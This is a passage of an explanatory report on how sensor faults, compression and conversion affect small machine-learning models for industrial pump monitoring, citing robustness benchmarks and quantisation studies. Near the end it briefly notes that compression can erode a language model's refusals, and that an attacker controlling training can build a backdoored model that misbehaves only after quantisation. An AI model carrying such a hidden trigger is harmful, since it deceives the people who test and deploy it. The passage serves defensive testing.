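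Comparison has other weaknesses that averaging can't fix. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. If both drift by the same amount, the difference between their readings stays at zero. In the Berkeley laboratory, all the sensors' batteries ran low at about the same time. Sharma and colleagues could not use their comparison method there because it assumes that sensors fail independently. The two sensors on a pump share one battery, so they could also fail together.

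### Checks based on prediction

A device with only one sensor can compare each reading with a prediction from earlier ones. The difference is called the residual. A Kalman filter does this with very little memory, by keeping an estimate of the temperature and of how uncertain that estimate is. For each new reading it computes

residual = reading − estimate

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × residual

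The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the estimate is more uncertain relative to the sensor. The device flags a residual that is much larger than expected.

A Kalman filter is good at finding spikes but bad at finding drift, because its estimate follows the sensor. With a gain of *K* = 0.01, one reading a minute and a drift of 0.1 °C a day, the residual settles at (0.1 / 1,440) / 0.01, or about 0.007 °C, which is too small to notice next to noise of 0.5 °C.

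Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different forecasting method, which uses the previous reading and those from a day earlier. Predicting one reading ahead, it detected 96.7% of the spikes at the weather stations, but only 9% of the bad readings when the researchers added six hours of strong noise to one station's data. For the spikes, it wrongly flagged 0.02% of all readings. Only about 0.01% of readings were spikes, so roughly two-thirds of the flags were false, which is the same base-rate problem that rare pump failures create.

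Principal component analysis (PCA) can check many measurements together. It uses healthy data to find the few combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation. For instance, temperature and vibration may both rise with pump speed. The check subtracts the part of a new reading that these combinations explain and adds up the squares of what remains. A large total means that the measurements depart from their usual relationships, even if each is plausible by itself. However, PCA needs healthy training data, and a correct reading can look wrong when the pump handles a new liquid.

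*Tureis* trains a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on readings from all the sensors in a home. A program summarises each minute of each sensor's readings in two or four bits. During training, the network has to fill in a hidden sensor's bits from the other sensors over five minutes. After training, a sensor is probably faulty if its bits keep differing from the network's reconstruction. The program then hides that sensor from the network so that its errors do not obscure other faults.

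Borhani and colleagues tested this on recordings from five smart homes, with artificial faults added. It detected every case of drift and high noise. Spikes were the hardest to detect, but values frozen within the normal range and sensors that went silent were also difficult. Each minute of data took about 1.5 to 4.1 milliseconds to process on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. For the pumps, the method would suit a gateway but not a microcontroller.

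The result for drift probably does not apply to the pumps. The bits record how often a sensor reports and how sharply its values change, but not their level. A constant offset would leave almost no trace after the first jump, and a drift of 0.1 °C a day would also leave almost none. Each test segment lasted only six hours, so the drifts the detector found were presumably much faster. Half of the segments also contained faults, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in a home where faults are rare.

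Checks that need more computation therefore cannot replace the simpler ones. For example, a timer detects a pump that has stopped sending data more reliably than a transformer model does. Combining checks involves a trade-off between finding faults and avoiding false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues flagged any weather reading that at least one of their methods considered faulty, they found 98.9% of the spikes but wrongly flagged 3% of all readings. When they required every method to agree, they had almost no false alarms but found only 25% of the spikes.

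### Repairing a reading, or leaving it out

Once a check has rejected a reading, the device has to replace it or do without it. Replacing missing values with estimates is called imputation. Of the ten repair techniques that Goknil and colleagues describe, only four work on live data near the sensor. The others repair stored data later, which is fine for training a model but too late for decisions based on live readings.

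The repair that needs the least computation is to hold the last good value. It works for a short gap in a quantity that changes slowly, such as the temperature of a large casing. The device must keep the original measurement time with the value, or an old reading will look like a new one.

Interpolation fills a gap with a line between the readings on either side. It is usually more accurate, but it can't be done until the gap ends, and it removes any peak that occurred in between. Filling every gap with the median makes the data look less variable than they are, as Goknil and colleagues note. A model or alarm limit based on such data may treat normal variation as suspicious.

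Another sensor can supply an estimate if the two normally move together. Sharma and colleagues use the formula

estimate of *A* = mean of *A* + (covariance of *A* and *B* / variance of *B*) × (*B* − mean of *B*)

The covariance measures how strongly the two readings move together. Suppose sensor *A* on the bearing averages 50 °C, sensor *B* on the casing averages 40 °C, and the fraction is 0.8. If *B* now reads 45 °C, the estimate for *A* is 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54 °C. This estimate is reasonable while the pump is healthy. If the bearing overheats before the casing warms up, the estimate will still be 54 °C.

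Repairing readings can also help detect more bad ones. For weak noise lasting six hours, the one-step forecast alone found 7.4% of the bad readings. When the researchers first replaced suspicious readings with estimates from another sensor, the forecast found 40.2%, although comparison with the other sensor alone had already found 35.9%. False alarms rose from zero to 0.3% of readings, partly because the replacement step sometimes replaces good readings with worse estimates.

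Repair can hide a real event that looks like a fault. Suppose the pump's device rejects any temperature that differs by more than 2 °C from the last accepted one, and uses the last accepted value instead. A bearing fails and heats up by 3 °C a minute, from 50 °C to 80 °C. The device rejects the first reading of 53 °C and keeps 50. A minute later it compares 56 with 50 and rejects that reading too. Until the bearing cools down, the device will reject every reading and the neural network will keep receiving a normal 50 °C.

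A time limit on holding values would prevent this. After three rejected readings, for example, the device could stop repairing them and report the raw temperature with a warning. It should also keep the raw reading whenever it makes a repair. Sharma and colleagues advise against always discarding suspicious readings, because those that match no known fault may come from a real but unfamiliar event.

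Marking a value as missing is often the most honest choice, but the model must be able to handle missing values. A network built to take two temperatures cannot run on one. The company could train it on examples with missing values and an extra input that marks them, or have the device report "no result" when a value is missing. If the vibration recording fails the checks, the device can record again, and if the second recording also fails, it should send no score.

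## Testing the model with failing sensors

Data checks miss some faults, especially small offsets and slow drift, so the pump's neural network will sometimes score bad readings without anyone knowing. Robustness is how little a model's performance falls on such readings. The company can measure it before installing any pumps by adding artificial faults to good recordings.

### How the test works

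An engineer first measures the model's normal error by running it on clean recordings that were not used in training and have known correct answers. The engineer then adds a mild fault, such as a small offset, to one sensor's data and runs the model again. After that, the engineer increases the severity in steps, rerunning the model each time, and repeats the process for other faults and other sensors.

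The correct answers stay the same throughout the test, because a broken sensor doesn't change the pump's condition. A failing bearing is still failing when the thermometer reads 3 °C too low. Any rise in the model's error must therefore come from the sensor fault.

Engineers should add the simulated fault to the raw readings, before the microcontroller computes its features. Suppose a pump's vibration averages zero and has a root-mean-square of 1 unit. A constant offset of 1 unit raises the root-mean-square to √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the pump seems to shake 41% harder. But if the software subtracts the average first, the same offset has no effect. An engineer who altered the features directly would miss this difference.

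The engineer should count missed pump failures and false alarms separately. A sensor that reports half the true vibration can make a failing pump look healthy, while noise can make a healthy pump look as if it is failing. In a third outcome, a data check catches the sensor fault and the device reports "no result".

The test takes little computing time. Three sensors, eight faults and five severities make 120 combinations. Running each combination on recordings from 59 failing pumps and 3,000 healthy ones requires about 367,000 inferences. At 100 milliseconds each, one microcontroller would finish in about ten hours.

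### Three measures of robustness

The test produces hundreds of error figures, and there are several ways to summarise them. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, use three measures in their benchmark, MuViS-C. It covers virtual sensors, which are models that estimate something hard to measure from sensors that are already there. Their basic error figure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For fault *d* on sensor *c* at severity *s*:

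mPC = average of RMSE(*d*, *c*, *s*) over all faults, sensors and severities

rPC = mPC / RMSE on clean data

*s*_cross = the lowest *s* at which any RMSE(*d*, *c*, *s*) ≥ RMSE of the naive predictor

The naive predictor always predicts the mean of the training data. A model that does no better is useless, however sophisticated it is.

Suppose the pump company wants to estimate each pump's flow from its vibration and temperatures, because the pumps have no flow meters. It has two candidate models, and the naive predictor has an error of 20 litres per minute. These invented results are for faults on the vibration sensor:

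| Fault | Severity | Error of model A (litres per minute) | Error of model B (litres per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Offset | 0.25 | 7 | 9 |
| Offset | 0.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Offset | 0.75 | 21 | 11 |
| Offset | 1 | 27 | 13 |
| Noise | 0.25 | 5 | 8 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 8 | 10 |
| Noise | 1 | 9 | 10 |

For model A, the eight results with faulty sensors add up to 96, so mPC is 96 / 8 = 12 and rPC is 12 / 4 = 3. Its error first reaches 20 with an offset at severity 0.75, so *s*_cross is 0.75. For model B, mPC is 10, rPC is 1.25, and its error never reaches 20.

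Model B is more robust on all three measures, but it has the lower overall error only if the sensor is faulty more than about a third of the time. On clean data, A's mean squared error is 16 and B's is 64. Averaged over the faulty results, A's is 199 and B's is 102. A would be the better choice for most fleets, unless a single wildly wrong estimate could do real damage.

### Forecasting with faulty sensors

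*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents SensorFault-Bench, a benchmark for models that predict future readings. The benchmark has four datasets of hourly readings: air pollution in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic near San Francisco. Each model receives 96 hours of history. For air pollution and wind power, it forecasts one quantity for the next 6 hours. For the other two datasets, it forecasts every channel for the next 96 hours, with 7 channels for the transformer and 862 for the roads.

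The benchmark has eight fault scenarios. The fault strengths below are in standard deviations of the training data, so that one scale works for every sensor.

| Scenario | What happens at full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift (really a constant offset) | Readings are 0.75 too high |
| Attenuation | The signal shrinks to 25% of its size |
| Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | One reading jumps by 7.5 |
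| Time stretch | Half the history runs at a fifth of its true speed |
| Time compression | Half the history runs ten times too fast, then repeats its last value |
| Stuck sensor | The sensor freezes for almost the whole history |
| Missing data | All channels lose about half the history, and the last value fills the gap |

A severity *s* between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault:

strength = harmless value + *s* × (strongest value − harmless value)

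In every scenario except missing data, the number of faulty channels also rises with *s*, up to half of all channels. For the wind turbine, which has 65 channels, *s* = 0.5 means noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on 17 channels, and *s* = 1 means twice as much noise on 33. The program draws *s* at random for each of 10,000 test samples.

For each model, Windmann and colleagues report the mean squared error (MSE) on clean data, the MSE in the fault scenario that is worst for that model, and the degradation, which is the second divided by the first. Degradation is not comparable with rPC, which uses averages and unsquared errors. For example, a degradation of 1.44 is a rise of only 20% in RMSE.

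This table shows the models with the lowest errors, alongside Chronos-2 and a naive forecast that repeats the last value or the last day:

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest worst-scenario error | Chronos-2, clean / worst | Naive forecast, clean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | GRU, 0.281 | GRU, 0.352 | 0.349 / 0.429 | 0.353 / 0.477 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 0.368 | 0.401 / 0.466 | 0.389 / 0.514 |
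| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | DLinear, 0.548 | 0.496 / 0.718 | 0.634 / 0.817 |
| Road traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | ModernTCN, 0.728 | 0.602 / 1.150 | 1.270 / 1.537 |

On three of the four datasets, the best model on clean data was not the best under faults, but its worst-scenario error was never more than 8% higher than the best model's. On road traffic, PatchTST's worst-scenario error was 4% higher than ModernTCN's (0.759 against 0.728), but its clean error was 21% lower, so PatchTST would still be a sensible choice for many operators.

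More worryingly, retraining the same model can change how well it handles sensor faults. PatchTST, a transformer, had almost the same clean error on air pollution in three training runs, between 0.330 and 0.338, but its worst-scenario errors were 0.465, 1.154 and 0.445. In the run with the 1.154 error, the selection procedure had picked a version whose predictions could be disrupted by a single spike, which could not be seen from the clean results. The pump company should therefore repeat the fault tests for every new version of its model, even if the design hasn't changed.

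Low degradation can also be misleading, because a model that is inaccurate on clean data has little accuracy to lose. On the transformer data, the GRU (a recurrent network, which reads the history one step at a time) had the lowest degradation, 1.064. But its error on clean data was 0.664, worse than the naive forecast's 0.634.

Chronos-2, a foundation model trained on a wide range of data so that it can forecast new series without further training, did poorly. On clean data, it roughly matched the naive forecast for air pollution and did slightly worse for wind power. On the other two datasets, it had the highest degradation of any model, 1.448 and 1.911, and a stuck sensor was the worst fault in both. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 has to infer from context whether a flat line is a broken sensor or a steady process, though they did not test this. Its worst-scenario error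 was still below the naive forecast's on all four datasets.

One foundation model is weak evidence about the whole class, but a larger test found the same pattern. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets and found that foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst under faults. The faults were deliberately harsh. The program placed each one in a part of the history that mattered most to the forecast, and some spread from one sensor to others. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary faults.

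The most damaging fault depends on the task. Noise was usually worst when models forecast one quantity, and frozen or missing readings were worst when they forecast every channel. When Windmann and colleagues reduced the transformer task to oil temperature alone, the worst fault for all seven models changed from frozen or missing readings to noise or attenuation. The pump's network produces a single score, so noise and attenuation are sensible faults to test first, but this is only a guess because the network classifies pumps rather than forecasting.

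### Estimating quantities without a direct sensor

MuViS-C covers a wider range of tasks. Its nine datasets include air pollution, heart rate from a wristband, battery charge, a chemical plant, racing cars and tyre temperature. It uses ten types of fault: six that change the size or level of the readings, two that cut off high and low values, outliers, and a frozen sensor. Each test applies one fault to one sensor at one of 20 severities, and in most cases the maximum strength is 3 standard deviations. For the chemical plant's 33 sensors, this makes 6,600 tests per model.

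Brandt and colleagues compared six models. In the first two columns below, 1.0 would mean the lowest error on every dataset.

| Model | Clean error | Error under faults (mPC) | Ratio to own clean error (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |
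| TST (transformer) | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| PatchTSMixer (simple mixing layers) | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |

Boosted trees performed well in the benchmark. They add together many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The benchmark doesn't show why they are robust, but one plausible reason is that each decision in a tree only compares a reading with a threshold. Once a faulty reading has crossed the threshold, a bigger fault doesn't change that decision.

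On average, ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data and lost the most accuracy under faults, but the results differed between tasks. For heart rate, its average error rose from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute under faults. XGBoost was more robust, with its error rising from 9.5 to 12.4, but that was still more than twice ModernTCN's error. For tyre temperature, ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 11.4, which is worse on average than guessing the mean, while XGBoost's rose only from 3.7 to 4.4. Because the better model under faults depends on the task, someone choosing a model for pumps can't rely on a ranking from wristbands.

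Each model did no better than the naive predictor in at least one setting. On tyre temperature, five of the nine models (the six above and three hardened versions) reached this point at the lowest severity, 0.05. However, severity 0.05 isn't always mild. For a frozen sensor, it means a constant value only 0.15 standard deviations above the mean, which looks harmless but contains none of the sensor's information.

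These rankings also come from one training run per model and dataset. Given what happened to PatchTST in SensorFault-Bench, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

### What helps, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to put artificial faults in the training data. Windmann and colleagues tried this with seven types of fault that were related, but not identical, to the test scenarios, to see whether the benefit carried over. The benefit mostly did not carry over. On road traffic, average degradation fell only from 1.34 to 1.31, though it fell in all three training runs. On air pollution and wind power, the added faults helped in some runs and hurt in others. Accuracy on clean data hardly fell, so this is worth trying, but a company should probably train on the faults it expects to see.

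Brandt and colleagues tested three other remedies on TST, the transformer. Dropping sensors sets random sensors to their average value during training, so the model learns to work without them. Worst-case training, which security researchers developed against deliberate attacks, searches for the small change to the input that increases the error most and trains the model on the result. Self-supervised pretraining, in a form introduced by *From Faults to Features*, first teaches a network to reconstruct readings that a program has blanked out, shifted or made noisy. Engineers then freeze that network and train a small final part for the actual task.

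The table gives the change in error relative to the ordinary transformer, calculated from the averages over the nine datasets. The last row shows the result of replacing the transformer with CatBoost.

| Remedy | Clean data | Undetected faults | Known fault, sensor replaced by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping sensors | +27% | +10% | −24% |
| Worst-case training | +33% | −3% | −2% |
| Self-supervised pretraining | +20% | −11% | −15% |
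| Switching to CatBoost | −2% | −21% | −15% |

Worst-case training has the best rPC in the benchmark, 1.253, compared with 1.716 for the ordinary transformer. Almost all of this improvement comes from the denominator, the error on clean data, which rose by a third, while the error under faults fell by only 3%. For heart rate, the model was worse than the ordinary transformer both with and without faults.

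Worst-case training looked better in SensorFault-Bench. It reduced average degradation on air pollution from 1.38 to 1.25 with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but slightly increased degradation on road traffic. Tuning may explain why the loss of clean accuracy differed between the studies. Windmann and colleagues chose settings by clean error alone, which favours mild training perturbations, while Brandt and colleagues also rewarded robustness.

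Dropping sensors makes the transformer worse when a fault goes undetected, but it is the best remedy when a data check finds the fault. If the device replaces a known faulty sensor's readings with that sensor's mean, the model's error is on average 3.4% higher than on clean data, compared with 72% for the ordinary transformer. The model therefore works well with the checks on the pumps, at least for the faults those checks can find.

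Each remedy works best on faults that resemble its training. The dropping method did best when a sensor cut off high and low values. At full severity, this fault flattens the signal to its mean, which is exactly what the model was trained on. The dropping method gave no protection against noise, because a noisy sensor still appears to work. Pretraining, which included shifted and blanked-out readings, did best on offsets, drift and frozen sensors. XGBoost was best on noise and outliers. No method led on more than four of the ten faults, so a company needs to know which faults its sensors have before it chooses a remedy.

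Some popular ways to improve accuracy make models less accurate when sensors fail. One is to rescale each recording by its own mean and standard deviation. In SensorFault-Bench, this reduced error on clean transformer and traffic data but increased the average worst-scenario error on every dataset. A likely reason is that a faulty sensor distorts the mean and standard deviation, so rescaling by them distorts the rest of its readings.

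Some forecasting models for networks of many sensors convert each sensor's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pool the embeddings from all the sensors. If a sensor fails, a placeholder goes into the pool and can make the forecasts for healthy sensors less accurate. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) present a newer remedy, which is to train the model to predict the missing embedding from the surviving sensors.

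The tests used three networks of road detectors in California. On one network, pooling made forecasts 42.9% more accurate than treating each detector separately, but when half the detectors failed, the pooled model was 7.4% worse than the separate one. Completing the missing embeddings kept the advantage at 42.0%, with no measurable loss of accuracy when every detector worked. On the other two networks, the ordinary pooled model kept advantages of 35.8% and 29.1% despite the failures, but completing the embeddings was still much more accurate.

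This method needs a list of the failed sensors; without it, errors rose by 31% to 38%. The method also adds at least 1.2 million parameters, about 15 times as many as the whole vibration model of Vasilache and colleagues, so it belongs on a gateway rather than on a pump. It helps only if one sensor's readings help predict another's. For electricity customers, pooling improved accuracy by only 4.4% in the first place, and completion made no measurable difference.

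### Cameras

Fault testing is older and more standardised for images. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to photographs at five severity levels. It is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, visibly loses accuracy starting at level 3 for one kind of noise and level 4 for another. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object entirely, so results at that level reveal little about the model.

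Newer benchmarks cover models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds that robustness does not depend simply on the number of parameters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. A larger or more accurate model will therefore not necessarily cope better with a dirty lens.

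Cameras can also fail completely. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes training a robot-control model by replacing a camera's view with a black image in 20% of the examples. This also helped when a camera froze on an old image. Success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% when the scene camera froze, and from 0% to 30.0% when the wrist camera froze. The robot still failed at least 47% of the time, so it would need a way to detect the frozen camera and stop.

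### What these tests leave out

Real faults often occur together. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a surgical force sensor whose eight channels share four optical fibres, so one broken fibre disables two channels. MuViS-C never disturbs two sensors at once. SensorFault-Bench can disturb many, but it gives them all the same kind of fault and chooses most of the sensors at random. The pump's sensors share a battery, so the company should also test noisy vibration readings together with two faulty temperature readings.

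Sensors may also fail when predictions matter most. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports that sensors in fusion experiments tend to fail when the plasma is most unstable, because heat and electromagnetic disturbances damage their signals. A pump that shakes badly enough to loosen its own sensor would be a similar case. Adding faults to randomly chosen recordings would underestimate this problem.

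Neither benchmark includes a feedback loop. The pump monitor only reports, so a wrong score does not affect the pump's later vibration. When a robot acts on a bad reading, its movement changes what its sensors read next, and small errors can build up until it falls over. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of sensor dropping to robot control. A robot controller needs testing in a simulator or on the robot itself, because recorded data does not change in response to its decisions.

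Finally, the severities are not estimates of what happens in the field. Brandt and colleagues took their limit of 3 standard deviations from a common rule for spotting unusual values. Windmann and colleagues chose theirs partly to make datasets comparable, and warn that the scores cannot be used to certify safety or set operating limits. To estimate severities in the field, the pump company needs recordings of faults in its own sensors. Its pumps normally discard the raw vibration data, so technicians who find a loose or broken sensor should save a recording before fixing the sensor.

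## Compressing the model and running it on real chips

After a model passes its tests, one program usually compresses it, another (a converter) translates it for the chip, and new code on the device prepares the input. Each step can change the model's answers, so the company has to check whether the model on the pump gives the same answers as the one it tested.

### How quantisation works

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model fits and runs on a small chip. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, so 80,000 parameters take up 320 KB. Storing them at 8 bits each reduces that to 80 KB. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) add that 8-bit arithmetic is faster and uses less battery, and that some AI chips cannot do floating-point arithmetic.

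The usual method divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. For 8 bits, the formula in Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, becomes

stored integer = clamp(round(*x* / *s*), −128, 127)

value read back = *s* × stored integer

Here *s* is the step size, or scale, and "clamp" replaces anything outside the limits with the nearest limit. For numbers between −1 and 1, *s* is 1/127. The number 0.30 becomes 0.30 × 127 = 38.1, so the device stores 38 and reads back 38/127 = 0.299. Within the range, the error is at most half a step, or about 0.004.

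Choosing the range is harder for the intermediate results, because they depend on the input. The compression program estimates their range from sample inputs. According to Qiu and colleagues, if there are too few samples, some values in real use fall outside the range and the clamp cuts them off, and if the samples include an extreme outlier, the steps become too coarse. For example, if a loose sensor produces one value of 50 when normal values lie between −1 and 1, the step size is 50/127 = 0.39, and the device reads back everything from 0.20 to 0.59 as 0.39.

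Using several scales instead of one also makes a large difference. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options. Rounding its parameters to 4 bits changed 76% of its answers with one scale for each table of parameters, but only 5.5% with a separate scale for every 32 parameters.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

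Suppose the original pump network classifies 950 of 1,000 test recordings correctly. The compressed version gets 20 of those wrong but corrects 20 of the original's mistakes. Both are 95% accurate, yet 40 answers have changed. The flip rate measures this:

flip rate = inputs whose answer differs from the original model's / all inputs

Here it is 4%. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed evaluating compressed language models by counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Others also count changes from one wrong answer to another.

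In one comparison in Singh (2026), *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, two 4-bit versions of the same language model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points on a set of maths problems. But on 17.66% of the problems, one version was right and the other wrong. Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of these, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right.

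The same thing happens with image models. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five models with four common tools and compared every answer with the original's. All 34 exact 32-bit conversions gave the same answers as the original, but the 8-bit versions did not. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, so its accuracy on 7,854 images fell by only 0.15 points. Yet its answers differed from the original's on about 320 images, a flip rate of 4.07%, including roughly 100 where one wrong answer replaced another.

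Two of the other models were easier to diagnose because their accuracy collapsed. The result also depended heavily on the conversion tool. For EfficientNet, a small network often used on phones, 8-bit conversion changed 17% of answers with one tool and 98% with another.

Even a low flip rate can matter when failures are rare. If predictions for 0.5% of healthy pumps flip to "failing", the fleet gets about 50 new false alarms a day, but the requirement allows about 10.

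Proving that two models are equally accurate can take a lot of data. Singh gives a formula for the number of test items needed to have an 80% chance of showing this, if there is truly no difference:

items needed = *p* × (2.49 / *m*)²

Here *p* is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right, and *m* is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy. If the two versions disagree on 0.2% of healthy pumps, the pump company needs about 12,400 healthy pumps to show that compression changes the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Repeating the original requirement test on the compressed model would be more useful and would take only 3,000 healthy pumps, provided none raised a false alarm.

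Reports on compressed language models often give a measure of how far the probabilities moved instead of a flip rate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that one such measure, total variation, predicts the flip rate well. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives two options 0.55 and 0.45, and the compressed model gives them 0.52 and 0.48, the total variation is 0.03. An average of 0.03 implies about 3% of answers flip. Across 802 altered copies of 19 language models, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05. But Khan and Tiwari found that the rule failed when they deleted layers, so it is safer to count flips directly when both models are available.

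### Unfamiliar inputs, confidence and refusals

Compression can do more damage on inputs unlike the training data. Khan and Tiwari measured flips on questions from the same family as the training data and on questions from public benchmarks:

| Compression | Answers changed, familiar questions | Answers changed, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit parameters, grouped scales | 1.3% | 5.9% |
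| 4-bit parameters, grouped scales | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

The difference may be less serious than it looks. The original model did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar questions, so many flips probably replaced one guess with another. Rane also found that, where 8-bit conversion preserved accuracy, most flips occurred on images for which the original model gave its top two classes similar probabilities. Still, readings from a faulty sensor are also unfamiliar inputs, so the pump company should repeat its sensor-fault tests on the compressed network.

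Compression can damage a model's calibration while leaving its answers almost unchanged. Khan and Tiwari found that deleting six layers changed only 0.9% of answers on familiar questions but raised expected calibration error from 5.9% to 39.2%. This metric groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 3.6% without using any labels. This method divides the model's raw scores by one number, called a temperature, before turning them into probabilities, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. The error after scaling was 7.1% on questions in a new format, so the improvement did not fully carry over. All the data in these calibration tests were synthetic, with labels written by language models.

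For the pumps, calibration affects the alarms if the threshold is not 0.5. Suppose the company uses 0.9 to avoid false alarms. A compressed network that makes the same choice between "failing" and "healthy" but gives more extreme scores will exceed 0.9 more often. The company should therefore choose the threshold using the compressed network's scores, and monitor calibration after installation.

Language models on phones and other devices need a separate safety test after compression. A refusal is one of several possible outputs to a dangerous request, and rounding could turn a narrow refusal into an answer. Accuracy on school-style questions is weak evidence that refusals have survived compression. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with benchmark accuracy similar to the originals were significantly worse at free-form writing. A sensible safety test would give the original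 and compressed models the same dangerous and harmless requests, then count new harmful answers and new unnecessary refusals separately.

Testing the compressed version also matters for security. Rounding turns a range of original values into one stored number. Someone who controls the training can exploit this to build a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only once quantised, so testing the original would not reveal the problem.

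Tests should use the exact file that will go onto the devices, because repeating the compression can produce a model that gives different predictions. When Rane compressed ResNet-50 to 8 bits twice, using the same method but different sample inputs, the two versions gave different predictions on 3.44% of images, almost as often as either differed from the original.

### The same model on different devices

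In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) placed five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. Each phone photographed the same pictures of bottles and bags, and one network classified all the photographs. Accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other.

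The differences came mainly from how phones process photographs. Converting the same raw photographs with two image programs, as a stand-in for the phones' own processing, produced this kind of disagreement for 14% of them, and saving them in four file formats produced it for 9.7%. The processors had almost no effect. When the researchers sent identical image files to five phones, the disagreement rate was 0.64%, apparently because the phones opened JPEG files differently. With PNG files, the rate was zero.

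Later work suggests that processors matter more for 8-bit models. Rane cites an experiment in which Shin (2026) ran one quantised model on seven kinds of hardware. The 32-bit version gave the same top answers everywhere, but the 8-bit answers were identical only on chips that used the same low-level integer routine. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning video codec, reports that no two graphics or AI chips produced identical outputs from a small test model. Tiny differences usually leave a classifier's answer unchanged, so this result does not mean that every chip would classify pumps differently.

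Some phone software makes advance testing harder because it creates part of the program on the phone itself. *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on phone models, explains that common tools generate code for each phone's chips after installation. So two phones can receive the same model file but run different instructions. Rane's tests used desktop-type processors, not phones, so their flip rates may not match those on a real phone.

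For the pumps, the company should test at least one device from each generation of chip and sensor. Cidon and colleagues reduced disagreement between an iPhone and a Samsung from 7.2% to 4.2% by training with ten photographs per class from the second phone. Training with a few recordings from each type of pump sensor might help in the same way.

### Mistakes in preparing the input

The code that prepares the input is often a source of larger errors than quantisation. An engineer may write it in one programming language for training and again in another for the device, and a mismatch normally produces no error message. Qiu and colleagues introduced common mistakes one at a time into image classifiers on Android phones:

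| Mistake | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A different method of resizing the image | 1–3 |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19 |
| Pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20 |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39 |

Similar mistakes can affect vibration data. If the model was trained on acceleration in *g* and the device uses metres per second squared, every reading is 9.8 times too large. If the code assumes 6,664 readings a second but the sensor takes 6,400, a vibration at 100 Hz appears at 104 Hz. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) lists other causes of error in audio and time-series data, including clipped peaks and irregular timing.

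A converter can introduce a mismatch even if the original code was correct. *AIPC* (2026), which covers Qualcomm chips, warns that conversion tools may rearrange the input data. On a pump, the network might expect all the readings from one axis and then all those from the next, but receive readings from the three axes interleaved.

Software can also misread the model's output. Rane notes that one tool's 8-bit models return an integer that the surrounding software must multiply by the scale. On the pump, software that skipped this step would read a score of 0.30 as 38. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, nearly every pump would then raise an alarm.

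Other failures come from bugs in the tools. Qiu and colleagues found that one quantised network scored 0% on a phone because of a faulty routine for one type of layer. In 2026, Rane found five converter defects while following the documented steps. In two cases, the converter produced a model file without reporting an error, and the problem appeared only when the device tried to load the file.

### When the hardware changes a number

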